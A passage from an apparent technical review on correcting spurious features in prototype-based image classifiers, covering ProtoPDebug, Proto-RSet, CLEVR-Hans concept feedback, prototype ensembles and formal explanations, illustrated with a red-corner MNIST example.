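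In the first experiment, the researchers added a coloured square to the training photographs of three out of five bird species, using a different colour for each of the three. The test photographs had no squares. ProtoPNet learned the squares as prototypes, and its test score dropped sharply. Given one forbidden patch for each colour, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on clean photographs. An earlier method that uses masks of the relevant pixels did worse, even with a mask for every training photograph. ProtoPDebug sometimes learned a prototype of water, which was not among the forbidden patches.

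Natural backgrounds took more work to correct. For five species with especially misleading backgrounds, the first prototypes included branches and sky. When a person rejected the branches for one species, the network instead learned a prototype of a chain that also appeared in that species' photographs. All the prototypes were acceptable after two rounds of corrections. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and one species, whose score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, accounted for most of the gain.

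The method also improved a classifier for COVID-19 in chest x-rays, where marks from the imaging process can reveal which collection an image came from. On x-rays from other collections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor. If the score refers to the positive cases, about a third of the test set, a classifier that always answered "positive" would score 0.51.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, made such corrections much faster. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the image network and the prototypes fixed and looks for all final layers that work nearly as well as the best one. If w* is the best set of weights and H describes how steeply the loss curves around it, the loss for other weights w is approximately

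ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. To remove a prototype, the system sets its weight to zero and checks whether any part of the ellipsoid remains. If none remains, it warns the user that removal would lower accuracy too much.

Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and recruited 31 people online to remove the affected prototypes. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average, and the computation took 2 minutes, compared with 94 minutes for ProtoPDebug. However, the researchers told participants to look for coloured patches, so the study didn't test whether people can find an unknown spurious feature. Removing the prototypes made the network's reasons better, but accuracy on held-out photographs fell by 0.5 percentage points on average.

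Sometimes removing a flawed prototype greatly reduces accuracy. In a network that classified skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues identified 10 of 21 prototypes as duplicates or as focused on something other than the lesion. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. When they also removed the tenth, despite a warning from Proto-RSet, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

Neither method would work for the red corner without changes, because deleting the prototype for 3 would also delete the digit.

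### Correcting the step from concepts to classes

A network can recognise every concept correctly and still base its answer on the wrong one. Stammer and colleagues built a dataset called CLEVR-Hans to study this. It consists of computer-generated scenes with several objects, each with a shape, size, colour and material. The smaller version has three classes:

| Class | Objects that define it | Spurious feature in training |
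|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test scenes, the large cube in class 1 can have any colour, and the small sphere in class 2 can be metal or rubber.

Their neurosymbolic model first lists the objects and their attributes, using a network already trained to recognise them. A second network then predicts the class from this list. Unlike a neurosymbolic predictor, the model learns from examples how to map concepts to a label.

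To correct the model, the researchers calculated how much each attribute contributed to a prediction and added a penalty when these contributions differed from the true class definition. They simulated the human feedback by supplying the definitions themselves. For comparison, they gave an ordinary image network masks that showed which objects mattered. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Scenes with the spurious features | Test scenes |
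|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary network, corrected with masks | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Neurosymbolic model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Neurosymbolic model, corrected through concepts | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Masks hardly helped because the cube and its grey colour occupy the same pixels, whereas feedback about concepts can refer to the colour separately. On a larger version with seven classes, masks raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, and concept feedback raised the neurosymbolic model's accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0%.

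Stammer and colleagues also tried a single general rule, "never use the colour grey". Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The average accuracy on the other two classes must therefore have fallen from about 96% to 83%, even though the rule was correct.

A neurosymbolic predictor given the class definitions in advance would have avoided this problem, because its rule for class 1 wouldn't mention colour. Background knowledge therefore prevents an irrelevant concept from affecting the label, but only if the network recognises the concepts correctly. If the first network had learned to recognise large cubes by their grey colour, which is the kind of mistake the red corner causes, the correct rule would have passed that mistake on to the label.

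### Using several prototypes for each class

Prototypes can reduce dependence on a spurious feature if some of the available data break its link with the class. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested this without logical rules. The researchers trained an ordinary network, froze everything except its final layer, and replaced that layer with 15 sets of prototypes, each with one prototype per class. They then averaged the sets' predictions.

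The researchers found these prototypes by gradient descent, not by averaging labelled examples. To make the sets differ, they fitted each set to a different random selection of held-out images. They also added a penalty proportional to |p · q| for any two prototypes p and q of the same class, which pushes the two towards being perpendicular. One prototype for land birds might then respond to forest backgrounds and another to the birds themselves.

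The main measure was *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the network classifies worst, such as land birds photographed over water. The table compares an ordinary network with two ways of refitting its final layer on held-out images. Deep Feature Reweighting, an older method, refits an ordinary linear layer. None of the methods used group labels during training.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Refitted linear layer | Prototype ensemble |
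|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land and water birds) | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 57.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| ImageNetBG (objects on changed backgrounds) | 76.8% | 74.4% | 87.9% |
| NICO++ (objects in unfamiliar settings) | 35.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the improvement came from refitting on held-out images. These images show each kind of bird equally often over land and water, so a bird's background doesn't predict which kind it is. Prototypes added only two percentage points, but they contributed more on the other three datasets. The ensemble reached 94.1% on Waterbirds when it started from a better-trained network.

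Using more prototypes helped modestly. On four datasets, going from one prototype per class to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7% of its original value, and adding more gave no further gain. To and colleagues write that they chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out images, which would require knowing which group each of those images belongs to.

The experiments suggest a simple way to correct for the red corner. A network that relies on a spurious feature often still represents the relevant one, as the example network does with shape. Replacing the labelled threes with a single plain 3 moves the prototype for 3 from (0, 3) to (0, 0). All four kinds of image in the first table are then closest to the right prototype, without further training. Mixing threes with and without the corner works less well. With one of each, the prototype is (0, 1.5), and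 a plain 3 is still closer to the prototype for 8. Whoever chooses the examples therefore has to know about the corner, or at least have images from another source.

### Whether the prototypes reveal the problem

People could find spurious features more easily if the prototypes showed what a network relies on. Schlinge and colleagues (2025) evaluated ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet with 22 measures. On the bird photographs, prototypes from all three often covered background, ProtoPool's most and ProtoPNet's least, even though the researchers had cropped the photographs around the birds. Many prototypes looked meaningful in a single photograph but matched several different parts across the test set.

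Chen and colleagues proposed removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes automatically. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this, the number of bird prototypes fell from 2,000 to about 1,892, but the remaining prototypes covered nearly as much background as before. Their networks were less accurate than the originals, partly because of different training settings, so better-trained networks might have prototypes that cover less background.

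Even clear prototypes can give an incomplete explanation if a network displays only a few of those it uses. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with a network that distinguishes two kinds of penguin. It has five prototypes with these similarity scores and weights:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
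|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The total is 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. If the network shows only its strongest match, the explanation is "this is a royal penguin because it has a royal penguin's beak". But another image could have the same score of 8 for the royal penguin's beak and scores of 6 and 7 for the emperor's beak and neck patch. The total for emperor would then be 137, and the network would choose emperor, even though its strongest match would still be the royal penguin's beak.

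A formal explanation has to list enough scores to guarantee the answer. One method adds prototypes from the strongest match downwards and checks the worst case after each one. If the list contains only the royal's beak, the other scores could be anywhere from 0 to 8, and emperor could win by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch, with its score of 3, limits the remaining scores to at most 3. In the worst case, emperor then gets 81 and royal 95, so these two prototypes are enough.

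Real networks need much longer lists. In tests of ProtoPNet, an explanation needed about 9 prototypes on MNIST, 25 on photographs of cars and 239 on the bird photographs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it needed 897 out of at most 1,000. Except on MNIST, the ten strongest matches usually did not guarantee the prediction. Incorrect predictions tended to need more prototypes than correct ones (an average of 352 compared with 217 for birds), so an unusually long list could be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

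In 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to other prototype networks. On the bird images, a newly trained ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, ProtoPool needed 67 and PIPNet needed 18. PIPNet's final layer has no negative weights and many zero weights, so fewer prototypes can change the result.

A short formal explanation can consist entirely of spurious features. PIPNet had the shortest explanations on the bird images, but Schlinge and colleagues found that its prototypes covered more background than ProtoPNet's. In the red-corner example, the distances to the class prototypes fully determine the answer, but they don't show whether an image is close to the prototype for 3 because of the digit's shape or the corner.

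Editing the image is a more direct test. Painting over the red corner of a 3 lowers the network's probability for a 3, with 8 as the only alternative, from more than 0.999 to 0.0003. But someone has to suspect the corner before they can run this test. Looking at the labelled images can raise that suspicion, and it takes very little time because there are only a few per digit.

### Tests of prototypes and rules together

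*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) combines prototypes with if-then rules on images of the digestive tract. The system divides each image into 196 patches, groups similar patches to find prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue, and describes each new patch by its similarity to them. A rule might classify a patch as abnormal if it is highly similar to a certain abnormal prototype. The system extracts these rules from the data, and they reproduce its classifier's decisions, so a spurious prototype would lead to a spurious rule.

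In Vasilakakis and Iakovidis's classification tasks, every patch of an abnormal image is labelled "abnormal", even if it shows healthy tissue or background. They warn that the abnormal prototypes may therefore represent the surroundings of a lesion. For finding polyps, they avoided this problem by using masks that marked the polyps exactly.

None of the studies discussed here tests prototypes together with predefined rules on planted spurious features. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's study and the Soft-PNet study combine the two, but they test for reasoning shortcuts instead. Bontempelli and colleagues planted coloured squares but used no rules, although they suggest adding prior knowledge to their method. Stammer and colleagues planted spurious colours and materials and used class definitions as corrections, but their model had no prototypes.

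Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by adding red corners to the training images of MNIST-EvenOdd, training the existing prototype systems on them and testing the systems on digits with randomly placed corners. In separate runs, the corners could appear with one digit, with one sum or only with the labelled images of one digit. Comparing each run with the same network trained without rules would show how much the rules protect against this spurious feature.
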